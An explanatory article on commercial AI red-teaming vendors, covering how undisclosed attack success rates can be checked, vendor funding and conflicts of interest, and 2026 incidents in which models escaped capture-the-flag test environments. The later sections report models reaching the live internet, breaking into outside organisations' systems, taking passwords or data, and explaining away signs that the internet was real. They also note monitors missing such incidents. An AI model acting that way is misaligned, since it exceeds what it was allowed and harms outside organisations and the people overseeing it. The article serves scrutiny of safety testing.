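# Commercial AI red-teaming vendors and the reproducibility of undisclosed safety tests

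## What a red-teaming vendor sells, and what it takes to check the result

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its faults. The laboratories that develop the leading models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, red-team their own models and also pay outside vendors to do it. They report the results in a system card, the document on safety tests that they release with a model. Vendors often don't disclose their attacks or scoring methods.

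In a hypothetical engagement, a laboratory three weeks from releasing a model hires a vendor for one of those weeks. The vendor gets online access to a near-final copy of the model, with some of its safety filters running. Its staff write down 50 forbidden goals, such as getting working instructions for breaking into a payroll system, and make ten attempts at each. They reword the request, invent a cover story, or split the task into pieces that look harmless. Another AI model marks the 500 answers, and one of the vendor's analysts settles the doubtful ones. Nine answers, spread across six of the 50 goals, count as real help, so the vendor reports a success rate of 12%. The laboratory prints one sentence in the system card: "External red-teamers achieved an attack success rate of 12%." The sentence is true, but readers can't tell from it what the vendor tried or what system it tested.

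### From war games to percentages

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent testers play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work.

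In computer security, a red team and its client agree on rules of engagement, the team imitates a particular kind of adversary, and afterwards there is an established process for warning everyone affected by a security hole. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming should count as a branch of computer-security red-teaming, but that it so far lacks much of the same procedure. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security ones, in which none of the AI papers described a preparatory stage before the attack. They also concede that programmers can often close an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix.

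In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six real exercises, five of them by companies on their own models and one a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it or what to publish afterwards. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some testers short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce; two other exercises lasted six or seven months. Three of the six led to published examples of bad behaviour, and only one to a full set of attacks, 38,961 of them. All six found problems, but none led a company to hold back its model. They wrote that offering red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater". Their list of questions for organisers included which version of the model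 was tested, what guardrails it had, and whether anyone could reconstruct the exercise.

The invented vendor did two jobs in its week. It found nine answers that the laboratory would rather not see in public, and it produced a percentage. A single success is enough for the first job. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E used "visual synonyms" to get sexually explicit pictures past its defences. OpenAI could strengthen the defences before release without knowing how common such tricks were. However, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote after a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

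A percentage is a different sort of claim, and laboratories and researchers now make it routinely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red teaming changed from a qualitative method for learning about weaknesses into a way to produce attack success rates, the share of attacks that a person or an automated judge counted as successful. The paper compares such a rate with the survival rate in a clinical trial, which applies to patients outside the trial only if those in it are representative of them. Likewise, the 12% describes the vendor's 50 goals, and treating it as a property of the model means inferring something about attacks that nobody tried.

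The two jobs also conflict, because finding faults means testing where trouble is likely, while measuring them requires a fair sample of what real attackers would do. As a general estimate, 12% is too high if the vendor's staff picked goals where they suspected a weakness, and too low if they used well-known tricks that the laboratory had already trained the model to resist.

### Who tests, and what they sell

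A laboratory's own red team has the closest access to the model but the least credibility with outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the company has a conflict of interest, because it judges whether a model is safe enough and also wants to release it, and that safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

Hiring a contractor removes part of that conflict and brings in skills the laboratory may lack, but the laboratory still controls a great deal. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside testers have mostly worked before release, on saved copies of a model that they reach through a software interface (API). The laboratory therefore picks the copy, and it also negotiates the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that the terms of non-public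 access are usually tailored to each case and rarely made public, and that the developer has much influence over the timing, the scope and what is published. Non-profit and government evaluators also depend on the laboratory for early access, even when it doesn't pay them.

An outside tester with no contract can choose any target and publish at will, but sees only what an ordinary customer sees. A laboratory may change the model or its filters between one day's test and the next without telling the tester, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Laboratories also have trouble reproducing outsiders' tests when they lack details about the system tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems and drew on consultations with 49 specialists. Developers said that to act on an outsider's report they need to know the model, the exact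 version, how the person accessed it and where the person was. Most of the reporting forms had a set field only for the model's name.

Vendors sell different products under the name "red-teaming". The oldest is skilled labour. Security specialists, or experts in biology or law, attack the model by hand and write up what they find. The client pays for their judgement, which no one can reproduce exactly. Vendors also sell software that automates the attacks. Typically, one AI model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and tries an improved version, repeating this thousands of times if the budget allows.

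Some vendors sell test environments, meaning the computers, software, scenario and instructions used to test a model. For a model that acts on its own, this might be an imitation company network with a planted weakness. The laboratory can run the test repeatedly without the vendor present. Other vendors run public competitions where anyone who signs up can attack one or more models for prize money. A competition gathers far more attacks than a small staff could write, though the entrants decide where to put their effort.

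One product, human testing, often turns into another, an automated test. Ahmad and colleagues describe how, for DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like those human testers had written, then used the larger set as an automated test. The system card for a later model might cite a score on that test long after the original testers have left.

### Three kinds of repetition

Scientists use three words for getting a result again, and the differences matter when the set-up is secret. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same set-up, reproducible if a different team gets it with the original team's set-up, and replicable if a different team gets it with a set-up of its own. *Artifact Review and Badging* defines the words this way for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which labels papers whose results others have checked. Older computing papers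 may use the last two words the other way round, because the ACM swapped them in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match other sciences.

The invented 12% could pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the vendor runs its 500 attempts again a month later and gets 12% again, which makes the result repeatable. The laboratory then gives every file to a second firm, which gets 20%, so the result is not reproducible. The figures differ because the vendor's analyst settled doubtful answers by a rule of thumb that was never recorded in the files.

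If the second firm does get 12%, but a third firm using its own goals and attacks gets 40%, the figure is reproducible but not replicable. The cause might be a poor choice of goals, or a mistake such as a marking program that counts any answer beginning "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even when the requested instructions follow in the next paragraph. A team that reuses the set-up will repeat the mistake and get the same wrong figure.

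A finding can also be replicated when the original test can't be repeated. If the laboratory deletes the near-final copy of the model after release, not even the vendor can run the test again. But two other firms, working separately on the released model, might still find that it gives in to long cover stories about as often as the vendor said.

Secrecy does not make a result irreproducible. It prevents anyone outside from finding out whether it is.

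### What a second team needs

No accepted standard specifies what a red-teaming report must contain. The closest is the set of 28 reporting criteria that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). They wrote the criteria for fixed question sets about chemical and biological weapons and warn that they are not sufficient for red-teaming, but many of them still apply. Together with other research on attack success rates, they yield seven things a second team would have to know to check the result.

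1. The model version. "Claude" or "GPT" is a family name, and each family has many versions and modes. The invented vendor attacked a near-final copy, which customers never used.

2. The safeguards switched on. A laboratory may lend testers a model with no protections, with some, or with everything that customers will meet. A rate from one of these says little about the others.

3. The attack material: the goals, the wording of the attacks, any attack software, and the instructions to the attackers. The last of these is easy to overlook. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, kept the attacking model and its method fixed and changed only the instructions, in 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that included examples went with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm went with lower ones. The attackers in the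 experiment were AI models, so it bears most directly on automated attacks, but all the instructions were adaptations of ones that real organisations had written for people.

4. The number of attempts. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

5. The test environment. This covers the scenario and any tools the model could use, and also dull settings such as the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and how much randomness it uses in choosing words.

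6. The grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a grader is only a stand-in, often a poor one, for the judgement that people care about. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the name of any model that did the grading and for a statement of whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts or another model.

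7. The rule for choosing which results to report. The vendor could have counted attempts instead of goals, and its nine successes in 500 would then have made 1.8%. It could also have left out a bad day, or a category of goals that embarrassed the client. A reader needs to know what the rule was and whether the parties fixed it before they saw the results.

The sentence in the invented system card supplies none of the seven. A team needs all of them to reproduce the 12%, but fewer to replicate it, since in a replication it will write its own attacks and build its own environment. It still has to know which model and safeguards the figure refers to, what counted as a success and how the vendor calculated the figure. Otherwise, if the replication produces 30%, nobody can tell whether the two results conflict.

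Laboratories and vendors usually give three reasons for withholding details of their tests. A vendor's attacks and environments are trade secrets that a competitor could copy. Some of the material is dangerous, because a working attack, or the model's response to it, could help someone do harm. A published test can also end up in the training data for later models, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen the questions.

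## The firms, their customers and their owners

Most of the vendors that keep their tests secret are young, private companies that don't publish financial accounts. Outsiders know their size only from funding announcements and what their executives tell reporters. Both make the companies look good, but they concern named firms and specific sums.

### The larger vendors

Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, sells test environments that laboratories can use to see whether a model will, for example, get past antivirus software or carry out a whole attack by itself. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and put its revenue at "millions" a year. According to CTech, the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart, $30 million from the venture firm Sequoia and then about $50 million from Sequoia and others. By September 2026 the company had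 50 employees and was raising more money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). The investors, led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital, had not yet settled the final terms. Thrive also led the October 2024 funding round of OpenAI, an Irregular customer, so the deal would give a large investor in OpenAI a share of Irregular too.

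Nevo told Globes that month that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", though the company's announcement a year earlier had named OpenAI as a laboratory it worked with. Anthropic and Meta are also customers. Firms in this trade use "works with" loosely, so a customer list compiled from press releases may mix long contracts with single jobs.

Gray Swan grew out of a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. It runs a public competition site, the Arena, and sells Shade, a program that automates attacks, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks bad behaviour in models already in use. It raised $40 million in May 2026. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) lists more than 20 customers and 11 recent system cards that cite the company, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The same announcement reports that the Arena has more than 15,000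 "researchers and security professionals". *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) gives a similar number but explains that it measures participation in a chat channel. Kahn also reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Laboratories also pay for the public contests. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the smaller Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the one Kahn describes. Gray Swan also runs private contests for laboratories, sometimes on models without their safeguards, and the entrants sign nondisclosure agreements. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. Wing Venture Capital, one of the company's main backers, praises it in *Investing in Gray Swan* for having a chief scientist "embedded at the center of frontier AI governance".

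Alice is older and has much more revenue. It started in 2018 as ActiveFence, tracking fraud and extremism for large online platforms, and now uses its archive of harmful material to write attacks on AI models. Alice (2026) announced in August that it had raised $140 million, bringing its total to $280 million, and that its annual recurring revenue was close to $100 million. The revenue figure includes the older business of protecting platforms such as TikTok and Amazon. The company said its AI business had grown more than 500% in two years but did not disclose its size. It claims eight of the ten leading laboratories as customers and names three, Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Dina (2026) reports in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, cited confidentiality when a Bloomberg reporter asked which models the company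 had tested.

Several smaller firms sell mainly to businesses that use AI. Mindgard, a spin-out of Lancaster University in England, raised $30 million, according to the university's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. Specialists in biology or deception are harder to compare with these firms, because many are not start-ups. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic credited the consultancy Deloitte, the contractor Signature Science and the non-profit SecureBio with helping to build its long virology tasks. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of the same model. Losing a laboratory as a customer would harm Irregular far more than Deloitte.

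Market-research firms sell forecasts of how large this business will become, but these are weak evidence because they project rough estimates several years ahead. A forecaster must decide what belongs in the market, such as whether to count Alice's income from social networks, and needs prices, which vendors seldom publish. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compared six commercial platforms and found public prices for one of them. Estimates differ widely even for a single company on a single day. Schwartz told Bloomberg that Alice was worth close to $1 billion, while the Israeli newspaper Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million. Dina points out that this gap could be twice the size of the investment.

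### OpenAI buys a testing tool

Some vendors now belong to larger companies, and in one case the buyer was an AI laboratory. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software businesses use to attack their own AI applications before customers do. A developer installs the program, writes a short file describing the application, and can have the tests rerun whenever the code changes. Ian Webster built the first version on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo told their users that the company had 23 staff by the time of the sale and that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool.

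OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that Promptfoo was worth $119 million after an earlier $22 million funding round. OpenAI got Promptfoo's staff and its technology, which it planned to build into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, making automated red-teaming a standard part of that product. The sale was still subject to closing conditions when it was announced, but by 9 November Agent Security Index listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

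The command-line program and its code library stayed open source. OpenAI promised to keep the existing licence, and in late October the project was still releasing new versions under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. If OpenAI closed later versions, a rival could continue developing the last open one. A rival can also read the code to see which attacks it contains and how it marks the answers. In that respect Promptfoo remains far easier to check than the private test environments and contests that laboratories buy from Irregular or Gray Swan.

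A rival laboratory using the tool must still trust OpenAI to maintain it fairly. Attacks become less effective as developers train models to resist them, and OpenAI now decides which new ones its engineers add first. It could neglect the attacks that work best on its own models without anyone writing dishonest code. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models", but that promise covers only whether the tool will run on a competitor's model, not whether it will test every model equally hard.

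It is also unclear what OpenAI can see. Promptfoo's free edition is limited to 10,000 attack attempts a month, which suggests that the company counts at least some of what its users run. If part of the work passes through Promptfoo's servers, an engineer at another laboratory who tests an unreleased model could be giving a competitor a list of the model's weak points. Running everything on the laboratory's own machines would avoid this. In their message to users, the founders made no promise about who at OpenAI could see test results.

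Sacra's analyst note *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that businesses using models from several laboratories will turn to neutral tools instead of Promptfoo, and suggests Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, and its competitor Zscaler announced in November 2025 that it was buying SPLX. Neither buyer is known for making leading AI models, so neither has OpenAI's particular conflict of interest, but both sell protection against the weaknesses that their testing tools find.

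Companies have also bought, or announced deals to buy, other testing firms. Cisco's 2024 purchase of Robust Intelligence has closed. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed when Agent Security Index updated its list six days later. The list gives Zscaler as the owner of SPLX, and Anaconda, a software distributor rather than a security company, as the owner of Enkrypt AI. It records only when the buyers announced those two deals, so it doesn't establish that either has closed.

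### Which way the money pushes

Whoever owns it, a vendor that works for laboratories has few possible customers. If Alice's count is right, Alice already serves eight of the ten most important laboratories, which leaves few to replace any that leave. Working for a laboratory also brings a vendor publicity, which it would lose along with the contract if the two fell out. Gray Swan's funding announcement emphasizes the system cards that mention the company, and in it one of Gray Swan's investors says that corporate security teams now want the tester the laboratories use.

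Laboratories are also repeat customers, because they release new models every few months and each needs testing. A vendor's report on one model can affect whether it is hired to test the next, which gives it a reason to be lenient even if the client never asks. The invented vendor could truthfully have reported 12% of goals or 1.8% of attempts, and its staff would have known that the client preferred the lower number.

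The laboratory picks the tester, and this would bias the published results even if every vendor were honest. Suppose that five firms test a model by five defensible methods and get attack success rates between 2% and 30%. The laboratory rehires the two with the lowest rates, perhaps because it sincerely thinks the others' attacks were unrealistic. After a few rounds, readers of its system cards see only low rates.

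This pressure to be lenient is limited because laboratories want to know about faults while they can still fix them cheaply, and a vendor that found nothing would soon look useless. Vendors therefore have less reason to be lenient in the private list of faults than in the final percentage and the sentence in the system card. A vendor can please its client by reporting many faults in the first week and very few after the repairs, and often that report will be accurate.

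Many vendors that test AI systems also sell products to fix the weaknesses they find. Madrona, another investor in Gray Swan, explains its stake in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* and writes approvingly that "Gray Swan's product and its lab work are the same work". One of Alice's investors says that "the tests tune the guardrails". Combining the two makes technical sense because a filter learns what to block from examples of real attacks. However, a frightening test result also helps sell a filter, so the vendor has an incentive to find serious problems before the sale. That incentive reverses once the customer has bought the filter, because the vendor's next test will be of its own product.

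Alarming results also bring in business when they are public. Denis Shilov posted on X about a way to get AI models to answer requests they should have refused. By the next morning the post had gone viral, and Anthropic invited him to test its models privately, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). He went on to found White Circle, a Paris company that sells software for controlling AI models. In November 2026 Alice published a test of 14 image generators that used 1,510 prompts its researchers had written to provoke unsafe images. Its headline finding was that half of all the outputs were unsafe.

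A vendor thus has reason to report a low attack success rate when a laboratory is paying and controls what is published, and a high one when it tests a non-client's model and publishes the result itself. If a system card reports 2% and a press release about another company's model reports 60%, some of the difference may come from who paid, but how much is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing one vendor's rates for clients and non-clients, using the same attacks and the same grader, and vendors keep the files needed for this private.

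Reputation and competition probably deter vendors from inventing results. A vendor looks incompetent if it passes a model as safe and outsiders break it on the day of release. Anthropic is a customer of Irregular, Gray Swan and Alice, so one vendor may well catch what another has missed. But the laboratory's own employees are best placed to compare different vendors' reports on the same model. Competition therefore rewards vendors for being useful to the laboratory, which benefits the public only to the extent that the public's interests match the laboratory's.

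The events of 2026 tested the argument from reputation. After models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google got out of Irregular's test environments and onto the internet, Irregular accepted part of the blame. Nevo says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the firm lost no clients and that its ties with them grew stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so. If he's right, a very public failure did not drive customers away, though the laboratories may have had good private reasons to stay, including their own share in the mistakes. Errors can hurt a firm's reputation only if they come to light, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice a success rate that was too low because of a bad grader.

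### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when a tester's pay stops depending on the client comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 a court had required the state's dirtier plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules already included safeguards that sound strict: auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not work for a plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports.

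The safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor chosen at random. The auditor's fee, 45,000 rupees, came from a central pool and was the same whatever the report said. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000, and the rest got 40,000.

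Near the end, the same colleges re-measured pollution at some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

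Under the new rules such false reports fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cut theirs. Some false reporting remained, and because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed.

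Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. Their account of why auditors misreported carries over most easily to AI. A client that chooses and pays its tester, and may hire it again, gives the tester a reason to become known for leniency, whether the client is an AI laboratory or a dye works. The failure of the old safeguards also matters, because certifying AI testers or making laboratories change vendors every few years would still leave laboratories choosing and paying their testers, as the plants chose and paid their auditors under very similar rules.

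The re-checks are harder to copy in red-teaming. An engineer who returned to a chimney ten days later used the same equipment and procedure as the auditor, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. But two honest red teams can get very different rates from the same model, so a re-check could catch a dishonest vendor only by reproducing the vendor's test from the vendor's own files. That would show whether the vendor reported the test truthfully, though not whether the test was good.

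Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable testers. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a virus, and a lottery might assign that job to a firm that specialises in hacking. Low pay seems a smaller problem in AI than in Gujarat, judging by how much investors have put into the vendors. But Gujarat's auditors had no filters to sell and no publicity to gain, so the experiment doesn't show how to restrain exaggeration.

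Finally, the plants in Gujarat had reason to fear an honest report. Each pollutant had a legal limit, and in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also took part in the research from the start, approving the changes and joining the study team. Attack success rates have no agreed legal limit. Paying vendors from a central pool could lead them to report those rates more truthfully, but a laboratory with a bad result would still decide for itself whether to act on it.

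## Irregular's test environments in 2026: one hidden fault at several laboratories

Irregular supplies test environments to several laboratories, so one of its mistakes can affect them all, whereas an auditor's bad reading in Gujarat affected one plant. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got onto the real internet during Irregular's tests and broke into the systems of outside organisations, in some cases taking passwords or data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and nobody noticed for months.

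### How the fault came to light

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common form of hacking practice. The tester hides a secret, the "flag", on a machine in an invented company's network, and the model has to break in and find it. Laboratories often switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, so that they can measure what the model itself can do. They then rely on the test environment to contain the model.

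An accident in a test unrelated to Irregular led to the fault's discovery. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then checked whether its own model, Claude, had ever done something similar. Starting on 23 July, staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in six runs, all of them in Irregular's environments. Four of the six runs had hit the same organisation.

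Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and Google at the end of the month. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August, but Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had felt that the incidents didn't require public disclosure. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few laboratories that had not admitted to a security lapse.

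*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May. That fits Google's, but not all the others. The earliest of three Anthropic incidents happened in April, and Meta's happened in early July, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). A fourth Anthropic incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January. The fault, or a series of similar ones, therefore lasted about six months.

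Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. The AI agents that searched transcripts for its July review had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator that was preparing to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. Anthropic found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

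Claude can misread such transcripts. Anthropic found that another of its AI monitors would probably have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. The larger search did catch that incident, which is some evidence that it would have caught similar ones.

### Comparing the accounts

Anthropic has published the most detail. OpenAI (2026) gave a shorter account, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* followed in mid-August. Meta gave its first account in a statement to reporters, including Gold (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes part of the same statement.

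| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta, in The Star | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the instructions said | This is a simulation with no internet access; no limit on where to look for the flag | Find hidden information in a simulated environment; no internet access | Not reported | The target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network |
| Who knew the connection was open | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, until the July review | Not stated; OpenAI describes a misconfiguration | Not stated; Meta describes a misconfiguration by Irregular | Not stated; Irregular calls the access unintentional |
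| How many incidents | Three in July, and a fourth added later | One, affecting one website | One | No total; "a handful of cases" from one underlying issue |

The two companies' accounts of the instructions are compatible. Irregular says models went outside the simulated network without being told to, and Anthropic says its prompt did not tell Claude to stay inside. A model could therefore look elsewhere without breaking an instruction, even if it had information about where its target was supposed to be. Anthropic wrote the sentence about having no internet access, which was false because the machines Irregular ran were connected. Either company could have discovered the error by testing the connection, and Anthropic concedes that a careful check before the tests would have helped.

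It is less clear why the connection was open. Anthropic calls the cause both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. A misconfiguration would mean that Irregular meant to close the connection and failed, whereas a misunderstanding could mean that Irregular left it open on purpose and assumed that Anthropic knew. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but in the same post it argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. EconoTimes reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, which makes misconfiguration more likely. Lahav also mentioned time pressure and said that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, presumably the day it learned of it.

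Irregular and Anthropic also count the scenarios involved differently. Irregular traces the whole issue to "a single evaluation scenario", in which its engineers gave an invented company a name that also belonged to a real website, and models from several laboratories attacked the real site. But Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and the name clash explains only one of them. Perhaps Irregular meant only that one, since most of its post is about it. If so, it was wrong to add that all the later disclosures concerned the same issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Adding up the laboratories' figures could also count some victims more than once, because models from different laboratories may have attacked the same organisation.

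Irregular concluded that the name-clash incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. Anthropic similarly blamed the set-up more than Claude in July, but partly withdrew that view in September. After rerunning portions of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic published the original transcript of that case, so outsiders can dispute its interpretation, but Irregular published no transcripts with its post.

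### What Irregular left out

On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether the fault had affected any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. But Irregular had told Google about its incident the week before.

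Irregular's post, published about a week later, gave little detail. The company said its customers had already described the incidents, so it would concentrate on its own test environments. It also said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own procedures. But Google had not commented and would not do so for another month. Further down, the post said more accurately that Irregular had waited for "some of the relevant parties". Anyone who relied on the summary at the top would have counted three affected laboratories when there were at least four.

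Irregular may have had little choice but to wait until Google was ready to be named. Vendors usually owe their customers confidentiality, and naming Google earlier could have broken a contract, although the terms are not public. But waiting let a customer decide when the public would learn how far the vendor's mistake had spread.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected reactions from security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the post included no dates, no name of anyone responsible for the repairs and no way to verify them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Woodward also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the name clash: its staff made a mistake, the real website was too obscure to find, and new websites can appear after a test is built.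 Each would need a different remedy. Irregular now proposes checking the names again before every run, which helps most if the website was new, but the company did not say whether it was.

Woodward went slightly too far, because readers could compare Irregular's post with what its customers had already published. Anthropic's July account described three different scenarios, which cast doubt on Irregular's account of a single scenario. But readers could not tell that the statement about timing was wrong until Google confirmed its incidents in September. Woodward was less critical of a later Anthropic statement. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski, both Surrey academics, called it "more candid than most", though they disliked how it repeatedly described software as if it had intentions.

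The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether it notified the organisations that the models attacked. Irregular states in its post that it ensured they were notified, so the report was unfair on this point unless the company has since edited the post.

In the same article Zack Korman, who runs a security-focused AI company, called the post "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec objected to what it said about monitoring, which he thought a testing firm should have sorted out before selling tests. Irregular said in its defence that hacking tests fill logs with suspicious activity, which constantly sets off ordinary monitoring software. It added that the incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", usually after hundreds of steps. This helps explain why software might fail to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but it is a poor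 reason for missing an open connection, because any internet traffic is a fault in an environment that should have no internet access, whatever the model is doing.

### How a government evaluator reported its own accident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had its own accident that summer. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems, and they stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week later, with a longer technical report.

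AISI reported that its experiment had 122 runs, with seven models and two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, models took actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. It counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35. AISI told GitHub, the software platform most involved, before publishing.

The cause was different from Irregular's. AISI had connected the internet on purpose, so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It admitted that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved, and that nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. It had also set up some prompts wrongly, so the model believed the task had no permitted solution.

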